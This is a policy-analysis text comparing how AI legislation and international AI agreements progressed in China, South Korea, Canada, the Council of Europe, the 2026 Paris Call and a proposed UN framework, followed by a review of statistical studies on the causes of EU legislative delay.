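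The regulations under the Cyber Bill should provide a better test of whether Washington has an effective veto over British AI law. If it does, ministers will keep to the narrow reading and collect information mainly from British operators. If ministers instead require American developers to test their models despite Washington's objections, the United States had influence but no veto.

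## AI legislation in China, South Korea and Canada

China's leaders face even fewer formal obstacles to passing a law than Britain's. The Communist Party controls both the ministries and the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), so by Tsebelis's method China has one veto player, the party leadership. Its regulators issued binding rules on generative AI in about four months in 2023, but China still has no general AI law. South Korea passed one during a constitutional crisis. Canada's bill died after two and a half years in Parliament.

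### China's interim measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dates below come from *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng.

| Step | Date in 2023 | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| CAC publishes the draft | 11 April | – |
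| Public comment closes | 10 May | 29 |
| CAC approves the final text internally | 23 May | 13 |
| Seven agencies publish the measures | 10 July | 48 |
| The measures take effect | 15 August | 36 |

China's rules on generative AI took 126 days to go from draft to taking effect. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months between draft and publication unusually quick.

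The longest step, which took 48 days, came after the CAC had approved its own text. Six other agencies issued the measures jointly with it: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. Getting their agreement probably took much of that time, but this is a guess because the agencies negotiate in private.

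The text changed considerably after the comment period. The table draws on Sun and Zeng and on the Library of Congress's *China* (2023).

| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Services not offered to the public | Unclear | Exempt |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
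| Illegal output | Prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Users' real identities | Providers must ask for them | No specific requirement |
| Fines under the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though regulators can suspend a service |

Not every change helped companies. Inspectors gained the power to demand training data and algorithms themselves, where the draft had asked only for descriptions.

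*China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the pushback against the draft as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other technology companies lobbied quietly. None of them had a vote, but Chinese companies often resist the government, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit scoring scheme.

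The companies' objections also came at a good time. Chinese leaders had seen from ChatGPT that their own industry was behind, economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The leaders wanted growth and had their own reasons to soften the rules, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved.

A fairer comparison for these four months is the EU's code of practice, which also filled in detail without a new law and took about 12 months. China was still faster, but by a much smaller margin than against the EU's AI Act, which took 39 months. Comparing the Chinese measures with the Act would be misleading because they are an administrative regulation, which agencies can issue without a vote in the legislature. The CAC had also already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and could reuse the registration system it had built for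 them.

### How Chinese ministries disagree

Chinese agencies have different jobs and compete for influence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has mainly been concerned with political control of online content, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is responsible for economic growth. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. This role was never announced, and Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the struggles between ministries.

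Singer and Sheehan explain that the order in which agencies sign a regulation partly reflects their influence, which affects their budgets and their officials' careers. The NDRC signed the 2023 measures second, directly after the CAC. The final text added articles on encouraging innovation and made agencies other than the CAC responsible for promoting AI.

Ministries also disagreed over a Chinese AI safety institute. In 2024 China wanted to join a new international network of such institutes, and foreign contacts said it would need its own institute to be considered. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy spent the late summer and autumn competing for control of it. The government finally chose a loose association of existing organisations, which launched in Paris in early 2025, after the network had held its first meeting.

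Like British government departments, the Chinese agencies are not veto players, because the party leadership can overrule any of them. Disagreement among them can therefore delay legislation by weeks when the leadership wants a result, and by years when it has not decided what it wants.

### The unpassed general AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans for bills it was preparing for the legislature. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that the State Council dropped the bill in 2025 and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI".

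Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has written widely on AI regulation, argued that the new wording did not make the law less important. Zhang thought the government wanted to coordinate a general law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular uses. Zhang also pointed out that bills often drop off these plans and pass later, as the Stamp Tax Law did, so one year's list is limited evidence of a bill's prospects.

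China's legislative plans for 2026 also gave little sign that an AI law was close. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's plan for the year, names 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI appears only in a third group of projects, which departments are to research and draft and the committee will review if circumstances allow. In the preface to its own plan, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but it left an AI law out of the lists that followed, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

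Officials kept making similar promises. The justice minister said in March 2026 that work on AI legislation would speed up that year, and a deputy repeated this in May, as Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised to accelerate a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

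Wang said developers would have to manage risks and disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that transition periods and regulatory trials in particular industries would ease the burden, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. The November commitment is more specific than the earlier ones, but Wang's agency does not control the legislature's timetable.

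Singer and Sheehan attribute the law's delay to the leadership's wish to help Chinese companies catch up. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because the bill stayed on the State Council's list in 2023 and 2024, when that wish was strongest, and disappeared in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had restored the leaders' confidence. Another possible reason is that a general law would have to settle which agency is in charge. Agencies can put off that question while they regulate one technology at a time.

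China's leadership may also feel little need for a general law because it can already control the AI services that worry it most through regulations, which it can change quickly.

### Chinese duties on severe risks

The 2023 measures do little about catastrophic risk. The CAC requires companies to register many AI services and test them before release, but Sheehan says the agency focused on political content for most of the past five years. The measures also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without breaching them. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act try to cover such internal use.

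Chinese regulators have recently paid more attention to severe risks. In 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China published the second version of an AI safety framework, which covers extreme risks such as loss of human control. It now guides the drafting of technical standards, and a new AI safety working group is leading many of them. The framework lists risks but sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

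The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article directs the state to support innovation and to strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. China was quick to regulate generative AI but, like the US Congress, it has not required developers of frontier models to have a catastrophic-risk plan.

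### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has one legislative chamber, the 300-seat National Assembly, and a president who can veto bills. A subcommittee merged several AI bills into one text in February 2023, but critics objected that it put the industry's freedom ahead of safety. The full Assembly had not voted on the text when its four-year term ended in May 2024, so the text lapsed.

Members of the new Assembly introduced their own competing bills, and the science and technology committee merged 19 of them into a single text, which it approved on 26 November 2024. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours, impeached Yoon on 14 December and impeached the acting president on 27 December. Between the two impeachments, on 26 December, it passed the AI Basic Act with 260 votes from the 264 members present.

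The parties had settled the Act's text before the crisis began, so the crisis sped up its passage less than these dates suggest. They also agreed on the main aim. The Act supports the AI industry as well as regulating it, so members who cared mostly about growth had a reason to vote for it.

The presidential veto also remained in force after Yoon's removal. His first stand-in, Han Duck-soo, vetoed six other bills on 19 December, a week before the AI vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, and the Act's 260 votes would have been far more than enough, so it would probably have passed under a sitting president too. The crisis threatened the Act mainly by taking up the Assembly's time, but the Act needed little of that time because its text required no further bargaining.

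The Assembly had also left much of the difficult detail to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10^26 training operations, the same as California's. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report to the ministry on what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on how people use a system.

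Public comment on the ministry's draft decree ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days after it closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Chinese regulators had changed far more after their 2023 consultation. But the South Korean ministry had consulted companies and others before it wrote the draft, so the formal comment period is a poor measure of how much it listened.

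The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly 13 months after the vote. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. South Korea may have been the first country to impose such duties on its own, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had begun in August 2025.

The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties. It did suspend most enforcement, with a grace period of at least a year for both fines and fact-finding investigations, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026). SB 53 allows penalties fifty times as large.

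IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act* argues that the government used the decree to neutralise the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The ministry's own documents described the intended effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism is largely right about enforcement, at least until 2027. But the duties are now in a statute, so a later government could enforce them without returning to the Assembly. Even then, the fines are so small that a large developer would have little to fear.

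South Korea's Act passed quickly partly because it required so little. The country avoided a long dispute in the legislature by postponing some decisions and most penalties, much as the EU left its code of practice and standards until after the AI Act had passed.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022, earlier than any of the frontier bills in Congress or the US states. It was the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases.

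AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define these systems later by regulation. The original text had no separate duties for general-purpose models. For the most serious offences, a company could have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

| Stage in the House of Commons | Dates | Approximate months |
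|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the vote on the bill's principles | 16 June 2022 to 24 April 2023 | 10 |
| Waiting for committee hearings | 24 April to 26 September 2023 | 5 |
| Hearings | 26 September 2023 to April 2024 | 6 |
| Clause-by-clause review, unfinished | April 2024 to 6 January 2025 | 9 |

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's Liberals had won 160 of the 338 seats in 2021, so they needed another party's support to pass a bill. In March 2022 the New Democrats, who had 25 seats, agreed to keep the government in office, and the two parties together had a majority until the New Democrats ended the agreement in September 2024. The bill was more than two years old by then, so minority government cannot explain most of the delay in the full House. It mattered more in committee, where opposition members could outvote the Liberals.

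The government's own amendments caused a more avoidable delay. On the first day of committee hearings, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said he planned substantial changes. Opposition members wanted to read them before questioning witnesses, but the full text of the amendments to AIDA arrived only on 28 November 2023, more than 17 months after the bill was introduced. The amendments defined the classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose AI. Like the European Parliament, the Canadian government was adapting its rules to ChatGPT, but Canada's committee had to hear witnesses on a bill that was about to change.

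The committee then worked through the bill in order, got stuck on the privacy sections, including a dispute over the proposed tribunal, and never reached the AI clauses. If the government had introduced AIDA separately, disputes about privacy could not have delayed it, though the AI clauses were contentious enough to have caused their own delays. Critics said the government had consulted too few people and left too much to later regulations.

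From late September 2024, a separate dispute over government documents halted most business in the House. Even if the committee had finished its work that autumn, the bill would have had little chance of a House vote, and after that it would still have had to pass the Senate.

Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every government bill still before it. The House can vote to revive such bills when a new session of the same Parliament opens, but an election was called before that could happen.

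Prorogation legally ended the bill, but the bill was already failing. It had spent nearly 31 months in the first of two chambers, and an election was due by October 2025 in any case. Even if the bill had passed quickly, its duties would not have taken effect soon, because the government expected to need about two years to write the regulations.

Without an AI law, Canada relied on voluntary measures. In September 2023 the government had published a code of conduct for advanced generative AI that companies could choose to sign, and in November 2024 it opened an AI safety institute to study the risks. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau and won the election, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Solomon soon said Canada had put too much emphasis on regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. The government did not reintroduce AIDA that year.

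### Fast regulations and expired bills

China's 2023 measures show how quickly a single veto player can make a rule once it wants one. Seven agencies with different interests agreed on the text within three months, and no opposition party or second chamber could reopen it. But China has no general AI law, so there, as in Britain, having few veto players was not enough to produce one.

The simple spatial model leaves out the end of a session or a legislature's term, so in it a proposal that can pass today can also pass tomorrow. In practice, a slow bill can run out of time even if a majority would accept it. How far this sets back a law depends on what the next legislature wants. South Korea's merged text lapsed in May 2024, but a new one passed within seven months because both main parties still wanted a law. Canada's AIDA lapsed in January 2025, and the next government had other priorities.

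Expiry puts some pressure on legislators to finish. The Chinese system largely lacks this pressure, since a bill can leave the annual plan and return years later without anyone having to vote on it. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027, and its sponsors will then learn whether their position is closer to South Korea's or Canada's.

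## International AI agreements that depend on consensus

International negotiations can continue past the end of a legislative term, which stopped Canada's bill and South Korea's first text. But any government can refuse an international rule it dislikes, and the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are among the hardest to persuade.

### How states agree

Under either unanimity or consensus, one determined state can stop all the others, though consensus lets a government with doubts stay silent.

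A treaty can avoid the need for consensus because it binds only the states that ratify it, or formally accept its obligations. Signing usually comes first and signals that a government intends to ratify. A state that dislikes the treaty can stay out while the others go ahead.

The drawback of leaving out a reluctant state is that it keeps its old rules. Suppose the bodies that prefer 8, 5 and 2 on the strictness scale are states with no AI law. The first two could sign a treaty at 7, but the third would stay at 0. If the third state is home to 80% of frontier developers, and each state regulates only its own companies, average strictness across all developers would be 1.4. A weaker treaty at 4 that all three joined would raise the average to 4. The advantage of including everyone is smaller if treaty members regulate every model sold in their territory, as the EU does.

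Domestic veto players can also block ratification. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is harder to get than the 60 votes needed for cloture.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international AI treaty. The members negotiated it over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part.

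The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, had the final say on the text. The organisation's statute lets the committee adopt a treaty with two-thirds of the votes cast, if they are also a majority of all members. The United States had no vote because it is not a member. In practice, however, the drafters sought consensus, and the United States had a strong bargaining position because a treaty without it would not have covered most of the largest AI developers.

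| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Negotiations begin | 2022 |
| Committee of Ministers adopts the text | 17 May 2024 |
| Convention opens for signature | 5 September 2024 |
| EU ratifies it | 15 May 2026 |
| Albania becomes the 21st signatory | 15 June 2026 |

Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day (Eunews, 2024). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

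The convention's 58 participants agreed on a text in about two years, while the EU's institutions took 37 months to adopt the AI Act. This suggests that the number of negotiators does not by itself determine the speed, but the convention was also easier to accept because it is much less detailed and a government could agree to the wording without promising to ratify it.

Bringing the convention into force is taking longer than negotiating it did. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three from the Council's member states, and then a wait of three to four months. A leaflet the Council issued after Albania signed lists only one ratification, the EU's. Since the EU is not a member state, at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. Even if all four had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until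 1 April 2027.

### Private companies and national security

During the talks the United States pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted to include companies. Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

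Governments also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption could apply to a frontier model while its developer is still testing it.

An early draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention, from January 2023, covered public bodies and companies alike. The final text is weaker on companies. Judging by the American position, the most likely reason is that negotiators wanted more countries to join. Defence was exempted for a different reason, since the Council's founding statute of 1949 already kept it out of the organisation's work. The exemption for national security was not purely an American demand, as France sought a similar one in the AI Act.

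The other governments have so far gained little from their concession. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, so the convention's main duties do not bind it. Even full ratification would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

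On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting followed up on talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed.

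The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, share information about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential ways to report concerns. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also committed to having ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than California's SB 53.

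Other promises in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have done neither.

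The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Companies' responses to earlier promises support that concern. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers including Google, Amazon and OpenAI pledged to define the severe risks they anticipated from their models, but MLex described responses to such commitments as patchy.

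Lists of the first signatories differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government published a list a day after the meeting that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Leaders of those three countries attended, so the Dutch government may have mistaken attendees for signatories, or the three countries may have signed slightly later.

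The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes as voluntary. The two companies evidently do not object to every voluntary commitment on safety, but it is unclear why they did not sign this one.

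The Paris Call took less than five months from the Évian summit because it avoided most of the steps that slow a treaty. It did not need ratification, and a government that disliked the text could decline to sign. The drafters also built on commitments from Seoul and the G7's earlier Hiroshima process. Other governments could join later without renegotiating the text, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

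### Does wider participation weaken an agreement?

Far more governments signed an earlier Paris declaration, from the AI Action Summit of February 2025. About 60 did, including China's, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) called the declaration vague and said it did almost nothing for safety.

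| Text | Participation | Content | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the United States but not China | Binding human rights duties, with a choice of measures for most companies | Two years to agree, but not in force more than four years after talks began |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | General principles, with little on safety | No ratification needed |
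| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at first, without the United States or China | Voluntary promises on testing, shutdown and sharing information | Less than five months after the Évian summit |
| Proposed UN framework | Open to all UN members | Still to be negotiated | The UN secretary-general wants it within a year |

The two Paris texts fit the idea that a smaller group can agree on more, but the hosts also wanted different things from the two meetings. In 2025 Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and the French government had deliberately moved its focus from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A 30-country summit with the same aims might have produced an equally vague text.

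Weakening a text does not always attract more signatories. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration from the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could stifle the industry. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, though ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain really wanted to stay close to Washington. If Britain's stated reason was sincere, a stronger text might have won it over while making American support even less likely.

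### The proposal for a UN framework

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a much broader agreement at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters as the summit closed, he asked for much less, calling on states to "begin discussions".

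Guterres suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. He will leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, is the most likely body to decide. Under the UN Charter, important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly also adopts many resolutions by consensus. The United States and China could not veto a resolution there, but the resolution would only be a recommendation.

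The UN Security Council can make binding decisions, but each needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, who include the United States and China. The UN General Assembly could instead adopt a treaty, which would bind only the states that ratified it. Neither route can impose duties on the United States or China without their consent.

The UN's previous work on AI suggests that a year is optimistic. In September 2024 the member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly took about 11 months, until August 2025, to formally establish them, even though neither can regulate anyone. Agreeing on independent oversight of AI companies will probably be much harder than setting up a panel that writes reports. The Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in 2027, would be an obvious occasion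 to discuss a framework.

### Effects on national laws

Governments may delay national laws in the hope of an international agreement. They might fear that strict rules would drive developers elsewhere, or expect to rewrite their laws once other countries agree on something different. In the bargaining models, this is a reason to wait for news.

There is little evidence that the need for consensus has delayed frontier AI laws. British ministers have argued that no single country can legislate for this technology, and Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement. Mark Carney has also called for international coordination and thinks the next six months will be essential, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026).

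Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Britain's Labour government had failed to produce one for two years before Burnham took office. Neither country had a finished bill waiting for a global deal, so international talks look more like a substitute for national legislation than the original reason the two countries lack it. The EU, South Korea and three US states all passed laws without waiting for an agreement.

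A common text can also give legislators wording to copy. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the Council of Europe's convention uses nearly the same wording. The shared wording probably made the definition easier to settle, but it did not help with the much harder dispute over foundation models.

Existing law and policy have often influenced the substantive duties in treaties, rather than the reverse. The convention puts existing EU policies on AI into an international framework, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators can also start from another legislature's law without waiting for a treaty, as the FRONTIER Act did when it took its definition of catastrophic risk from California.

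In his message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. This requirement could apply to Google and Meta even though they did not sign the Call. But France shares a single market with the rest of the EU, so the requirement would probably need a new EU law.

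## What large studies of legislation show about the causes of delay

The few AI laws passed so far differ in too many other ways to show how much a voting rule affects delay. Political scientists have looked for the effect in thousands of ordinary laws. Most of this work is on the EU, where every Commission proposal has a date and the voting rule has varied between subjects and over time.

### How to count proposals that are still pending

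Averaging the time that finished laws took can understate delay, because it leaves out proposals that are still pending. Suppose the Commission made ten proposals on the same day two years ago. The Council adopted six of them, after 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months, and four are still pending. The six took 11 months on average, but the Council took 14 months to adopt half of the ten.

The error is worse when researchers compare different years. Only the quick proposals from last year have become law so far, so averaging the time finished laws took makes recent lawmaking look faster than it is.

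Survival analysis avoids this mistake. Zorn (2007), in *Temporal Change and the Process of European Union Decision-Making*, traces the method to medical statistics and insurers' life tables. When a medical study ends, researchers keep the patients who are still alive in the data and record that they survived at least until then. Similarly, each of the four pending proposals counts as having lasted at least 24 months.

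The method estimates the hazard rate, the chance that the Council adopts a proposal in the next short period if it has not already done so. In the example, this chance was one in ten in month 6 and one in five in month 16, when only five proposals were left. Researchers then estimate how the voting rule, the subject and other factors change the hazard rate or the expected time to adoption.

In one common version, a factor with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected time by *e*^*b*. A coefficient of −1.36 gives 0.26, so the factor cuts the expected time by 74%. Some papers instead report effects on the hazard rate, where a positive number means faster adoption. Two papers can therefore report opposite signs for the same finding.

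### Voting rules, Parliament and disagreement between governments

The spatial model described earlier predicts which laws can pass, but not how long they take. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, Schulz and König therefore assume that when the pivotal government prefers the status quo, the governments that want change can offer it concessions, now or on a later law, and that this bargaining takes time. The wider the gridlock region, the more often they will have to offer concessions.

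Suppose seven governments' preferred policies lie at points 1 to 7 on a line. Under unanimity, they cannot change an existing policy that lies anywhere between 1 and 7. If five votes are enough, they cannot change one between 3 and 5. The range of policies they cannot change is called the gridlock region. Majority voting shrinks this region, so it should speed up lawmaking. A Parliament with a veto should slow it down if the Parliament's views lie outside the governments' gridlock region.

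Schulz and König studied the causes of delay in 5,183 proposals for binding European laws from 1984 to 1994. The Council had decided 3,708 of them by the end of 1995. Proposals that needed unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those under majority voting. A formal role for Parliament made a proposal take almost four times as long. Directives, which each country has to turn into national law, took 81% longer than other binding laws.

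These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of the voting rule. When governments wrote the treaties, they tended to keep unanimity for sensitive subjects such as tax, where agreement would be slow under any rule. The estimates control for broad policy areas, but the same area can include both sensitive and routine proposals.

Their raw figures also show that majority voting made a large difference to a proposal's chance of adoption only in the first 300 days. After that, the chance was about the same with or without it. Majority voting may mainly help the Council pass uncontroversial laws quickly, which would make it less useful for frontier AI.

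*Divergence or convergence?* (König, 2007) extended the work to more than 9,000 proposals from 1984 to 1999 and added a measure of disagreement: the distance between the two most extreme governments in each policy area, calculated from the election manifestos of each country's governing parties. Qualified majority voting sped up adoption. Parliament's participation slowed it, but by less than majority voting sped it up. In farming, trade and the internal market, proposals took longer when governments were further apart, but a fourth area, which the paper calls common rules, did not show this pattern.

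Only the directions of these effects are safe to use. The paper's table of variables codes Parliament's participation as 0 and its absence as 1, which conflicts with the signs in the results. One sentence also reverses the effects of both the voting rule and Parliament. Anyone who converted the printed coefficients into percentages could easily report the opposite of what König concluded.

The measure of disagreement is rough too. Toshkov and Rasmussen (2012), in *Time to Decide*, doubt that general party programmes show what governments think of a particular law. The distance between the most extreme governments also matters less under majority voting, since the Council can outvote an extreme government. Still, rough measurement usually makes an effect harder to detect, so a clear pattern in three large policy areas is good evidence that disagreement delays laws.

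### Did the EU's reforms speed up lawmaking?

Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) found that the EU began adopting directives faster long before the Single European Act of 1987. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. In those years, directives formally subject to majority voting took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity, which suggests that majority voting already had an effect. Golub used these figures to challenge the usual account, which Tsebelis shares, that national vetoes held up the Council until the Act brought majority voting into use.

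Golub concluded that the reforms of 1987 and 1993 had slowed lawmaking, even though majority voting itself saved time. The reforms extended majority voting but usually paired it with a larger role for Parliament. The cooperation procedure, which gave Parliament a second reading, lengthened the process by 147%, and codecision, which added a veto, lengthened it by 174%.

Both this study and Schulz and König's found that majority voting speeds up legislation and that Parliament's involvement slows it down. Their results seem to conflict because they differ over which effect is larger. When a law moved from unanimity, with Parliament only consulted, to majority voting with a formal role for Parliament, the two effects worked in opposite directions.

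| Estimates | Time under majority voting, compared with unanimity | Time with a formal role for Parliament, compared with consultation | Both changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and König | 0.21 times as long | 3.86 times as long | 0.8 times as long |
| Golub, for the 1980s | 0.87 times as long | 2.47 times as long | 2.1 times as long |

The whole gap comes from the estimates for majority voting, since Golub's figure for Parliament's role is the lower of the two. In Golub's figures, majority voting lost most of its speed advantage after 1979, when Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister and disputes over the EU budget grew worse. If that is right, majority voting saves much less time when governments are badly divided.

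### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the studies covered different laws. Golub studied only directives, arguing that they deal with more important matters. König replied in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (2008) that regulations, which apply directly in every country, are often just as controversial. He checked whether ministers had to discuss each of 8,475 proposals or approved it without discussion. From 1987 to 1993 they discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, but from 1995 to 1999 they discussed 10% of directives and 17% of regulations. The AI Act is a regulation, so a study of directives alone would leave it out.

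The results also depend on the statistical model. Some models assume that a factor changes the chance of adoption by the same proportion however old the proposal is. If majority voting helps mostly at one stage, a single percentage for the whole process would hide that. In 2007, Golub and Bernard Steunenberg let the effects vary with time. They found that the delay from the cooperation procedure outweighed the benefit of majority voting for the first eight months. The two roughly cancelled out for the next eight, and after that majority voting had the stronger effect.

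Researchers also have trouble separating the effects of events that happened together. Many of these studies single out a period, such as Thatcher's time in office or the years after new members joined, and attribute any change in speed to it. As König points out, a change in 1990 could reflect a new British prime minister, German unification or something else.

Studies disagree about whether enlargement slows lawmaking in the Council, as one would expect when there are more governments to satisfy. Golub found in 1999 that the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal had no significant effect. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) criticised the methods of four studies and found that enlargement had sped up the most important kinds of law. Hertz and Leuffen's *Too big to run?* (2011) found that enlargement slowed lawmaking because it made decisions harder to organise.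 Dimiter Toshkov questioned that result in 2017.

| Study | Laws studied | Majority voting | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and König | All binding laws, 1984–94 | Faster | No separate estimate |
| Golub, 1999 | Directives, 1974–95 | Faster | No significant effect |
| König, 2007 | All binding laws, 1984–99 | Faster | No separate estimate |
| Golub, 2007 | Directives, 1968–98 | Faster | Faster |
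| Hertz and Leuffen | Directives, regulations and decisions | Faster | Slower |

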